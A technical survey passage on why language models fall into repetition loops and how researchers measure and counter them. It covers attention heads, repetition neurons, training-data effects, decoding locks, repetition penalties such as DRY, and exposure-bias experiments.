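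| Layer 9, head 9 | Jumps at the second cycle, then fades slowly | Active early, but turns against the loop by the eighth cycle |
| Layer 8, head 12 | Favours the loop strongly | Favours other tokens |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Has little effect | Favours the loop strongly |

The two kinds of loop therefore share the first two heads in the table. In natural loops, these heads reach full strength only when the context contains two copies of the sequence, which an induced prompt has from the start. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts by other means and then triggers the copying mechanism. Before the mechanism is triggered, most heads push slightly towards the loop's tokens and none pushes strongly against them. In induced loops, most heads have very little effect, and a few push increasingly towards tokens outside the loop.

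This suggests that "repetition" covers more than one process, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers worked out what each head's output would predict and did not remove any heads to see whether the loops stopped. They also identified the shared heads by their effect on the output, not by the matching pattern that defines an induction head. The separation between the two kinds of loop is weakest in the 70-million-parameter model, which relies on the same two heads for both.

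### Repetition neurons

Besides attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Its internal units are called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before and the 30 tokens after the second copy began. A few neurons became much more active. The last layer had the most of these neurons, and the middle layers had a second cluster.

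Hiraoka and Inui then set the activity of these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy. Across 100 new looping texts per model, this removed up to 25 per cent of the loops, or 35 per cent with the best settings. In one text, Google's Gemma 2B had listed parts of a house as questions until it got stuck on "The driveway?" With 600 neurons switched off, it stopped the list and continued in ordinary prose. Switching the neurons on could start loops in texts that had none. In one case, Gemma finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of this effect may come simply from disturbing the network.

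Switching off repetition neurons can impair a model's performance, depending on which layers they are in. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify further inputs as patterned, such as "XHXH", or random, such as "ZEWF". They then removed either 250 repetition neurons from the middle or late layers, or the 3 per cent of heads that best fitted the definition of an induction head.

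| Components removed | Fall in recognition of patterned inputs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Middle-layer repetition neurons | 2–7 |
| Late-layer repetition neurons | 38–68 |
| Induction heads | 53–77 |

The ranges cover five tasks. Some of the drop comes from a shift towards answering "random". On strings like "XHXH", removing the induction heads lowered scores by 77 points on patterned inputs but raised them by 15 on random ones.

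Removing any of the three groups reduced loops in generated text. The benefit shrank again when the researchers removed more induction heads, and removing random heads also helped somewhat. Removing the middle-layer neurons gave the best balance between reducing loops and preserving performance. It lowered translation scores by less than 1 point of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, while removing the late-layer neurons lowered them by 4 to 12 points. This suggests that some of the components behind loops can be removed without much harm to in-context learning, although letter strings are a narrow test of that ability.

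### Repetition in the training data

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the training text. They sorted the documents in each of five datasets by their share of repeated word pairs, split each dataset into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding, and their output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

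Repetitive documents may differ from others in ways besides repetition, so the researchers also changed what a model could learn from the same documents. Their method, repetition dropout, finds sequences that occur more than once in a training passage and hides them from the attention heads, with a probability of 0.6 in this experiment. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

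| Training method | Repeated pairs, Wikitext-103 (%) | Perplexity | Repeated pairs, OpenWebText2 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1 | 22.0 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| Random dropout | 38.3 | 23.5 | 63.4 | 91.8 |
| Repetition dropout | 9.8 | 28.3 | 25.2 | 107.0 |
| Human text | 3.6 | – | 4.5 | – |

The control shows that most of the improvement came from hiding repetitions specifically. But the model also became worse at predicting human text, because earlier occurrences of a word help to predict later ones. Its log loss on Wikitext-103 rose by about 0.36 bits per token. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs and found that about a quarter concerned the subject of the article. Hiding the earlier occurrences of these pairs made the later ones noticeably harder to predict, but it hardly affected grammatical repetitions and stock phrases such as "pair of". A model thus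 learns to copy because articles repeat words related to their subject.

If the data is the cause, a larger model trained on similar text should still repeat itself, and even the largest OPT model often did. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, however, because all the models learned from text that contained repetition. Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the text, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on one of two sets of instructions and responses. Before fine-tuning, 48 per cent of the pairs in its output were repeats. That figure fell to 15 per cent with Alpaca, where 5.5 per cent of pairs were repeats, and rose to 54 per cent with a set built from Wikitext-103, where 10.3 per cent were. The two sets also differ in subject and style, but the instruction format alone clearly did not stop the repetition.

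### Whether the data and circuit accounts conflict

For the most part, the data account explains why training rewards copying, while the circuit account explains how the trained network copies. Repetition dropout is relevant to both accounts, because it removes the earlier occurrences that a copying head would need in order to learn. Li and colleagues regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text, which is compatible with induction heads carrying it out.

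Other work connects the accounts directly. Vera Zúñiga's review of the dispute, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), cites a finding by Aoyama and Wilcox that the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determines whether induction heads form. Danny Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found that repeated training data disproportionately damages induction heads. They showed a model the same data many times, whereas Li and colleagues studied repetition within a passage.

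The accounts conflict if the training data determines how much a model loops. Vera Zúñiga, an independent researcher, compared models of similar size trained on the Pile. Each run started from two random tokens, and the model repeatedly chose the most probable next token while seeing only the last two. Pythia 160M ended up repeating one token forever in 43 per cent of 96 runs, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-Neo 125M, a transformer from the same laboratory. The difference persisted across sizes, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and from 125 million to 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. Most of these models tended to reach a line break, but only the Pythia models kept producing line breaks from then on.

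Something other than the training text and the number of parameters must cause this difference. It could be the tokeniser, the order of the data or the training schedule, none of which the comparison held fixed. The result is also weak evidence about induction heads, since a window of two tokens leaves almost nothing to copy from. In four of six models the effect vanished once the window reached 16 tokens. The comparison is therefore a reason to doubt that data fully explains repetition, but it doesn't overturn the training experiments of Li and colleagues.

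### Training against repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty to the usual log loss. At each step, let $C_t$ be the set of tokens that have already appeared in the text, excluding the correct next token. The loss is

$$-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr),$$

where α sets the weight of the penalty. The second term grows as the model gives more probability to words it has used before. A further version has the model generate text during training and penalises the repetitions in it.

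The method of Xu and colleagues, DITTO, targets the self-reinforcement effect itself. It takes a sentence from the training data and repeats it until it fills the model's input of 1,536 tokens. For each token in each copy, the model then minimises

$$-\log\bigl(1-\left|p_{n,l}-\lambda\,p_{n-1,l}\right|\bigr).$$

With λ at 0.5, each token's target is half the probability it had in the previous copy. If "oranges" had a probability of 0.6 in one copy, its target in the next is 0.3. The researchers mixed this training equally with ordinary training so that the model would still copy names and phrases when useful.

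They compared the methods on Wikitext-103 with greedy continuations of 100 tokens. MAUVE, described earlier, measures similarity to human text. The third column gives the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one.

| Training method | MAUVE | Repeated four-word sequences (%) | Repeated sentences (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 44.2 | 14.50 | 25.7 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens only | 0.57 | 28.3 | 7.40 | 27.0 |
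| Unlikelihood, with generated text | 0.48 | 7.6 | 0.05 | 26.0 |
| DITTO | 0.77 | 22.0 | 2.85 | 24.3 |
| Human text | – | 1.1 | 0.01 | – |

Unlikelihood training with generated text removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues report that its continuations were usually irrelevant to the prompt. Human judges preferred DITTO's continuations to these 65 per cent of the time. Neither form of unlikelihood training eliminated self-reinforcement. When the researchers fed these models repeated sentences, the probability of the next copy still rose, whereas with DITTO it fell quickly. A version of DITTO trained on repetitions of only 150 tokens worked at first, but the probabilities slowly rose again in longer inputs.

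DITTO still left 20 times as many repeated four-word sequences as human text contains. It made little difference with top-p sampling, raising MAUVE from 0.94 to 0.96. Li and colleagues also got a much smaller benefit when they tried it on GPT-2 with greedy decoding: repeated four-word sequences fell from 32.6 to 28.3 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent under repetition dropout. The two studies used different models, prompts and lengths, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

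Li and colleagues argue that all such remedies work by discouraging the model from learning repetitions in the data. They tested this with ScaleGrad, a related method that favours words not yet used. The share of repeated word pairs fell from 47 per cent to 12 per cent when ScaleGrad penalised all earlier words, to 18 per cent when it penalised only those that were repeated, and to 23 per cent when it penalised an equal number of random earlier words. Penalising random words therefore achieved most of the reduction that targeting repetitions did, which weakens the claim that this one factor explains every method.

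These remedies also change the model's predictions. A model that halves the probability of every further copy will underestimate repetition in litanies, refrains and spam, where another copy is likely. Greedy decoding can be repetitive even with perfect probabilities, so training a model until its greedy output looks human may require probabilities that no longer match human text.

Developers still train against repetition in much larger systems. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a post-trained 27-billion-parameter model to work on bytes, the small units in which computers store text. In one version, 46 per cent of answers contained repeated sequences, compared with 6 and 13 per cent for two other models on the same prompts. Prompt instructions and decoding penalties both failed, so the developers trained the model further on its own answers, favouring those that did not repeat.

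## Why models fail to leave a loop

A loop ends when the program draws a token that doesn't continue it. The decoding rule can make this likely, rare or impossible for the same model probabilities. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculate the chance of leaving a loop but don't address how loops start.

### The chance that a loop survives

While a loop lasts, its text is known in advance. If a sentence has occurred three times, a fourth copy must add the same tokens in the same order. Researchers can therefore feed the repeated text to the model and read off the probability of every token that would continue the loop. If $Q_j$ is the product of these probabilities over one further copy, when the text already contains $j$ copies, then a loop with $k$ copies reaches at least $m$ more with probability

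$$\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1}Q_j.$$

If a loop is ten tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.95, pure sampling completes the next copy with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60 per cent, and ten more copies with probability 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. Top-p sampling at 0.9 always completes all ten copies, because the loop's next token has more than 90 per cent of the probability at every step and top-p therefore drops every other token.

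Chen and Wang call a position locked if the decoding rule leaves only the token that continues the loop. The condition depends on the rule:

- Greedy decoding locks a position if the loop's token is the most probable one.
- Top-p, with p above 0.5, locks it if the loop's token has a probability of at least p.
- Min-p locks it if the strongest rival falls below the cutoff. At a setting of 0.1, the loop's token must be more than ten times as probable as any other.
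- Pure sampling never locks a position, at any temperature above zero.

A loop becomes inescapable only if, at every position, the sampler can choose only the token that continues the loop, and this remains true in later repetitions. Suppose that nine positions in a ten-token loop meet this condition, but at the other position the loop's token has a probability of 0.85 and its strongest rival 0.10. Top-p at 0.9 keeps both and rescales them, which gives the loop's token 0.89. The model then completes ten more copies of the loop 33 per cent of the time instead of always.

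Lowering the temperature makes locks more common if the program applies temperature before truncation, as the widely used Transformers library does by default. With a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, any position locks if the loop's token had an original probability of at least 0.823. If truncation comes first, as in llama.cpp, temperature has no effect on locks because it only reweights the tokens that remain.

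These results and the bounds on penalties below are mathematical, so they hold for any model that assigns next-token probabilities, including base models. Chen and Wang measured how often real loops lock, but only on eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated 150 passages per model up to 200 times. The passages were mostly English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, with some handwritten dialogue, list items and code. With top-p at 0.9, 71 to 100 per cent of the passages stayed locked throughout the last ten copies, depending on the model, and with min-p at 0.1, 85 to 100 per cent did.

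### Escape from loops in base models

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the same probabilities in base models. Greedy decoding from 40 short openings ended in a loop 37 times for each of two models, the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia 160M. In each copy of the repeated text, Farid found the position where the loop was weakest and compared the probability of the loop's token with that of the most probable alternative. In the median GPT-2 loop, the loop's token was 1.4 times as probable as the alternative in the second copy, 10 times in the sixth and 38 times in the twentieth. The lock condition for min-p at 0.1 is a ratio above 10 at every position, so about half of the GPT-2 loops would have had no exit by the sixth copy.

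In most of the loops, the ratio then levelled off. If the chance of escape stops shrinking, a model using pure sampling will always escape eventually. If the chance keeps shrinking fast enough, a loop can last forever even without a lock. For example, if the chance were 1/4 in one copy, 1/9 in the next, then 1/16 and so on, half of all loops would never end.

A loop that would eventually end may still outlast the text. Half of the GPT-2 loops lasted to the end of a 320-token text at a temperature of about 0.53. In 200-token samples without truncation, 68 per cent ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. Loops were also harder to leave in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters, the largest size Farid tested.

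Chen and Wang found the same with instruction-tuned models, which they asked for lists, tables and other structured text. They ran 360 generations per setting and counted the loops that continued to the limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Setting | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
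| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation helped less than raising the temperature, so the problem is only partly that truncation removes every token that would end the loop. Without truncation those tokens remain possible, but at a low temperature their probability can be so small that this makes little difference.

Raising the temperature after a loop has begun is less useful. When Farid did this automatically with GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.3, the share of texts that ended in a loop fell from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts still repeated themselves more than nearly all human text does. At a temperature of 0.5, deleting each loop back to its first token and sampling again removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to the text already written, which neither method changes enough.

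### Bounded and growing penalties

Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount however often the token has occurred, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. Samplers usually apply both before truncation, so the penalties can keep other tokens available where truncation would otherwise leave only the one that continues the loop.

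Whether a presence or frequency penalty lets a model leave a loop depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the loop's next token has a probability of 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1, and none of its rivals has appeared before. Top-p sampling at 0.9 always picks this token as long as its odds are at least 9 to 1. A penalty of d divides the odds by e<sup>d</sup>. A presence penalty of 2 reduces them to 135 to 1 and doesn't grow with repetition, so the model keeps picking the token however long the loop runs. A frequency penalty of 0.5 grows with each copy. After ten copies it reaches 5 and reduces the odds to 6.7 to 1, which allows other tokens to be sampled.

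A bounded penalty therefore only raises the probability threshold at which locking begins. With top-p at 0.9, a maximum penalty of 1 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, a maximum of 2 raises it to 0.985, and 3 to 0.9945. If the probabilities of the loop's tokens level off above the threshold, the loop stays locked.

A growing penalty can guarantee escape, but the proof has to allow for rivals that have also appeared and so carry penalties of their own. Chen and Wang rely on the tokens that have not appeared. If these have a total probability of r, and the loop's token has a probability of q and a penalty of d, its new probability is at most

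$$\frac{q\,e^{-d}}{q\,e^{-d}+r}.$$

This bound falls to zero as d grows, provided r doesn't shrink just as fast. Under top-p, the loop then ends with probability 1.

A frequency penalty keeps growing as a loop repeats only if it counts tokens over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. In a loop of ten different tokens, each one occurs at most seven times in that window, so a penalty of 0.5 per occurrence never exceeds 3.5. At the position in the example, the penalty would have to exceed 4.7.

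The multiplicative penalty, which most open-source programs offer, divides positive logits by a number such as 1.3 and multiplies negative ones by it. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that adding the same constant to every logit changes the size of this penalty, though it would otherwise leave the probabilities unchanged. At 1.3, a logit of 10 loses 2.3. The same token loses 4.6 if we first add 10 to every logit, and nothing if we subtract 10. Hollows shifted the logits of five models up by 5 and then down by 5, and 58 to 96 per cent of the greedy tokens differed between the two runs. Four of the five were base models, including GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B.

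Chen and Wang added each penalty to top-p at 0.9 and measured how many passages stayed locked throughout the last ten copies:

| Penalty | Passages still locked, range over eleven models (%) |
|---|---|
| Presence, 1.0 | 19–100 |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 15–99 |
| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | 7–99 |
| Frequency, whole text | 0 |
| DRY | 0–2 |

Gemma 2 2B had the lowest figure in each of the first three ranges. In the other ten models, at least 77, 56 and 31 per cent of passages were still locked, respectively.

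### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises tokens that continue a repeated sequence, rather than every token that has appeared before. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several programs for running models at home include it. At each step, the program finds the longest match between the end of the text and an earlier passage. If M tokens match, it lowers the logit of the token that followed the earlier passage. With the default settings, the reduction is

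$$0.8\times1.75^{M-2}$$

for any M of at least 2. A three-token match costs 1.4, and a ten-token match costs 70, which is far more than any model's preference for a loop in these tests.

Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested DRY on three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. DRY reduced the share of steps that extended a match of at least four tokens by 47 per cent. Penalising random tokens equally often had almost no effect, so the benefit came from using matches to choose which tokens to penalise.

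Some sequences have to repeat, such as the speaker labels in a dialogue or the field names in a table. DRY therefore never penalises line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, which are called sequence breakers, and no match can extend across one. Weidmann and colleagues found that without breakers, DRY penalised tokens that the format required at 28.4 per cent of steps, and with them at 1.2 per cent.

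The exemption caps DRY's penalty for some loops. If the longest stretch between breakers has g tokens, M can never exceed g − 1, however often the loop repeats. In a log that repeats the line "Lamp: lit" forever, a colon or a line break comes before every word, so no match reaches two tokens and DRY applies no penalty. With six tokens between breakers, the penalty stops at 4.3, and a position stays locked under top-p at 0.9 if its token has a probability of about 0.9985 or more before the penalty. With eight tokens, the penalty can reach 13.1, which is enough to break most loops.

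Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into ordinary sentences and repeating them. They pooled the passages from all eleven models that locked under top-p alone:

| Tokens between colons | Still locked with DRY |
|---|---|
| 2 | 387 of 387 |
| 4 | 385 of 410 |
| 6 | 249 of 407 |
| 8 | 1 of 415 |
| 12 | 0 of 412 |

When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 passages.

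Loops that arose by themselves followed the same pattern. Across six models, including one with 35 billion parameters, DRY reduced the number of loops from 448 to 199. The remaining 199 all had at most seven tokens between breakers. Loops are most common in structured text, where DRY is also weakest. With DRY's recommended settings, Qwen3 4B looped in 21 per cent of structured texts and in none of its prose.

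Chen and Wang propose a second penalty that counts copies instead of measuring the length of a match. It applies when the last 24 tokens have occurred before, ignores breakers, and triples with each further recurrence. They tested it on five models with 1,800 structured generations per setting:

| Decoding | Generations with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
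| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count penalty | 34 | 0 |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

Removing the breakers from DRY also eliminated loops in both models tested, but it reduced the share of valid JSON from 31 to 18 per cent in one and from 27 to 11 per cent in the other.

### The accuracy that penalties cost

A penalty can't tell a loop from a repetition that the text needs. In the tests by Hollows, a multiplicative penalty of 1.3 reduced the share of valid JSON from 97 to 23 per cent, because JSON constantly reuses its brackets and commas. Mathematics also reuses expressions from line to line. Chen and Wang measured accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems:

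| Model and test | Recommended settings (%) | With DRY (%) | Change with the count penalty alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 94.4 | 91.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH-500 | 83.0 | 68.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.4 | 78.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.2 | 38.8 | −1.0 |

In one solution, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. More often, when DRY caused Qwen to fail a MATH-500 problem, it ran out of space before finishing.

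Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. Llama 3 70B scored 92.1 per cent on GSM8K without DRY and 92.0 per cent with it. They searched for matches only in the last 1,024 tokens, whereas Chen and Wang searched the last 4,096. The shorter range accounts for only part of the difference, since Qwen still lost 9 points on MATH-500 with it. The larger model and easier problems may account for the rest, but Weidmann and colleagues did not test Llama 3 70B on MATH-500.

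The harm from DRY is most obvious when the task requires repetition. Chen and Wang asked two models to copy a sentence several times, repeat a chorus after each verse, or put a fixed line in every item of a list. Both models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time without DRY and 10 to 12 per cent of the time with it.

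## Exposure bias and the tests of whether errors compound

A loop is an extreme case of a model's own text making what it writes next worse. The general problem is called exposure bias. A base model learns from prefixes that people wrote, but in a rollout it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. If each error makes another more likely, quality should fall faster as the text gets longer.

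### Copying an expert

The idea comes from imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of a car at the edge. If a small steering error takes the program towards the edge, it has little to copy and is likely to make another error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell showed that, in the worst case, the total penalty from such errors grows with the square of the task's length.

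The bound follows from looking at the first error. Let the task have $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon_t$ be the program's error rate at step $t$ in the expert's recordings, with an average of ε. Until its first error, the program has done exactly what the expert did, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case every later step is wrong too, which makes $T-t+1$ mistakes. The expected total is therefore at most

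$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon.$$

With 200 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 40 mistakes. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.2.

Errors do compound almost this badly in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen that fits a very simple sequence, in which each symbol should repeat the one before. A model that copies the previous symbol but flips it once in 1,000 steps is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time when given correct prefixes. When it continues its own text, one flip makes every later symbol wrong until the next flip corrects it, and the formula gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps.

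Ross and colleagues also derive a bound that grows only in proportion to length. Here ε is the program's average probability of error in the situations that it gets into itself. The bound also depends on $u$, the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The derivation starts from a run in which the expert takes every step. The program then takes over the steps one at a time, from the beginning. Each handover changes a single decision, which the program gets wrong with an average probability of ε, adding at most $u$ to the total cost. All $T$ handovers together therefore add at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert can always recover from a wrong step within five steps, $u$ is about 5 and the bound in the example falls from 40 mistakes to 1. If the expert can't recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

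A program trained only on the expert's recordings may have a much higher error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' training method, the program therefore acts, the expert gives the right decision for each point, and the program is trained again with those answers added to its data. They used it to teach programs to play a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Using DAgger on a base model would be impractical, because people would have to supply the right next word after the model's own flawed prefixes, on the scale of its training data.

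In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues brought the problem to text generation, warning that errors "can accumulate quickly along the generated sequence". Ranzato and colleagues called it exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015).

### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of the worry comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A Japanese notebook page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his wording. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

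$$(1-e)^n.$$

With e at 0.01 and n at 200, the chance of a correct answer is 13 per cent. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but says it cannot remove the problem. Halving e only doubles the length at which the chance falls to 13 per cent. He concludes that language models need to stop generating text one token at a time.

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound and that the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable.

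Suppose that at each token, a correct text has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and a text in error has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. The share of texts in error, x, levels off when as many texts go wrong as recover. Then 0.01(1 − x) = 0.10x, so x is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

| Tokens written | Texts in error if errors are permanent (%) | Texts in error with 10% recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
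| 10 | 9.6 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 | 9.1 |

A text that recovers still contains the error, and in both columns 87 per cent of texts have at least one error by token 200. A story can still work with a clumsy sentence in it, but a faulty line makes a proof fail unless a later line corrects it. The recovery rate may also change over the course of a text. In a loop, for example, it tends to fall with each repetition.

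The forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects to the assumption that errors are permanent, arguing that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. Theorists still use the assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) studies how quickly the chance of an acceptable text falls, and assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

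*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Errors that compound are not independent, and at the same overall error rate they can leave more texts free of errors. Suppose that 1 per cent of all tokens are wrong. If the errors are independent, 13 per cent of 200-token texts contain none. If the errors come in runs of ten, runs start in only a tenth as many places, and about 82 per cent of texts contain no errors, but the rest contain many more errors each.

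Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry little risk of error. They cite measurements in which only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If one token in ten carries a 1 per cent risk, a 200-token answer is correct 82 per cent of the time. But the decline is still exponential, and at 2,000 tokens the figure is 13 per cent. The chance of a correct answer stops falling only if the number of risky tokens stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues expect this in some tasks. It is plausible for an answer that depends on a few decisions, but less so for a novel, where every chapter adds facts that must be kept consistent.

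### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, tried to measure directly how errors accumulate. They needed an expert that could give the right next-token probabilities after any prefix, including a bad one. No record of human writing provides these, so they used a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikitext-103 as the expert. They tested the ordinary GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens.

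At every position, the researchers compared the two models' predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the model's log loss on tokens drawn from the expert's distribution, minus the expert's own. Let $\epsilon$ be the average divergence per token on prefixes from the expert, and $R$ the total divergence over $l$ tokens on prefixes that the model wrote. Without any accumulation, $R$ would be $l\epsilon$. The excess error is

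$$\frac{R-l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}\times100\%.$$

Total error grew near-quadratically with length, and the excess percentage near-linearly. The excess also depended on the decoding rule:

| Decoding rule | Excess error (%) | Repeated four-token sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61.0 | 89.9 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 69.7 | 80.9 |
| Pure sampling | 39.4 | 18.8 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 24.8 | 15.6 |
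| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4 | 16.9 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7 | 22.2 |
| Human text | – | 2.7 |

Perplexity can't measure this accumulation because it averages the log loss on human prefixes, so it reflects only $\epsilon$. Comparing the measures at different lengths, Arora and colleagues found that log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on the expert's prefixes, but only 0.4003 with the average error on the model's own.

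The curve is near-quadratic in shape, but GPT-2's error stayed much closer to the level expected without accumulation than to the theoretical worst case. Over 512 tokens, the worst case is 512 times that level. GPT-2's error was 1.4 times that level under pure sampling and 1.7 times under beam search.

Arora and colleagues argue that modelling can't be the cause of the degeneration, because the decoding rule changes the excess error without changing $\epsilon$. But the extra error of greedy decoding comes partly from the rule itself, so only the row for pure sampling can show whether the model's probabilities are at fault. The measure also doesn't match human judgement. Top-p has more excess error here than pure sampling, but Holtzman and colleagues found in their tests that its output was much harder to tell from human text than pure sampling's.

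The stand-in expert is another weakness. It had learned to write like Wikipedia, while ordinary GPT-2 writes like the web in general. If a rollout drifts away from the encyclopedia style, the two models' predictions will differ more even if the text is good. We also don't know whether the expert's predictions are right after a prefix full of repetition.

### Recovery from damaged prefixes

An experiment three years earlier had suggested otherwise. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), reasoned that if a model's own prefixes harm its writing, human prefixes should improve it. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103 and gave it a 20-token prompt and a prefix from either a human article or its own output. The model then wrote 20 more tokens using pure sampling.

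The researchers used BLEU to measure how much each set of continuations overlapped with human text. For a more exact test, they used a large trained model's output in place of human text and trained a smaller model on it. They then knew the true next-token probabilities after any prefix and could measure how far the small model's probabilities were from them. Finally, paid workers rated continuations from 0 to 5 for quality and for consistency with the context. The figures below are ratios, and a ratio above 1 means that the model did better with human prefixes. The two rows marked "scrambled" compare intact human prefixes with ones whose words were shuffled.

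| Measure | 20-token prefix | 40 tokens | 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| BLEU, scrambled | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 |
| Distance from true probabilities | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Distance from true probabilities, scrambled | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 |
| Human rating, quality | 1.005 | 1.012 | 1.007 |
| Human rating, consistency | 1.038 | 1.031 | 1.033 |

Human-written prefixes helped by 1 to 4 per cent at most, and the benefit didn't grow with length. Prefixes of up to 100 tokens gave similar results on the automatic measures. Scrambled prefixes clearly harmed the text, but the harm shrank as the model went on writing. After 120 scrambled tokens about an Australian air force officer, the model produced orderly sentences about a wing commander and his wing's victories. This is an example of what He and colleagues call self-recovery, which they suggest counteracts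 exposure bias.

The model recovered its fluency, but it may not have corrected any errors. BLEU compares short word sequences and doesn't measure whether the new text agrees with the old. The distance measure does take the prefix into account, but only by comparing what the model would put next with what a good writer would. If the prefix says that a lighthouse keeper took up his post before he was born, a model that smoothly explains this away may score well on both measures. He et al. acknowledge a related limit, which is that a model that doesn't use the context at all has no exposure bias and passes their tests.

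### Whether the two experiments conflict

Arora and colleagues' excess error and He and colleagues' distance ratio measure much the same thing, since both divide a model's error on its own prefixes by its error on the expert's prefixes. A ratio of 1.02 corresponds to an excess of 2 per cent. The difference in length explains part of the disagreement, since 60 or even 100 tokens give errors little room to build up.

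It probably doesn't explain all of it. If the average excess under pure sampling rose in a straight line to 39 per cent over 512 tokens, it would be about 5 per cent over the first 60, and the excess at the sixtieth token itself would be about 9 per cent. He et al. found 1 to 3 per cent there and no upward trend.

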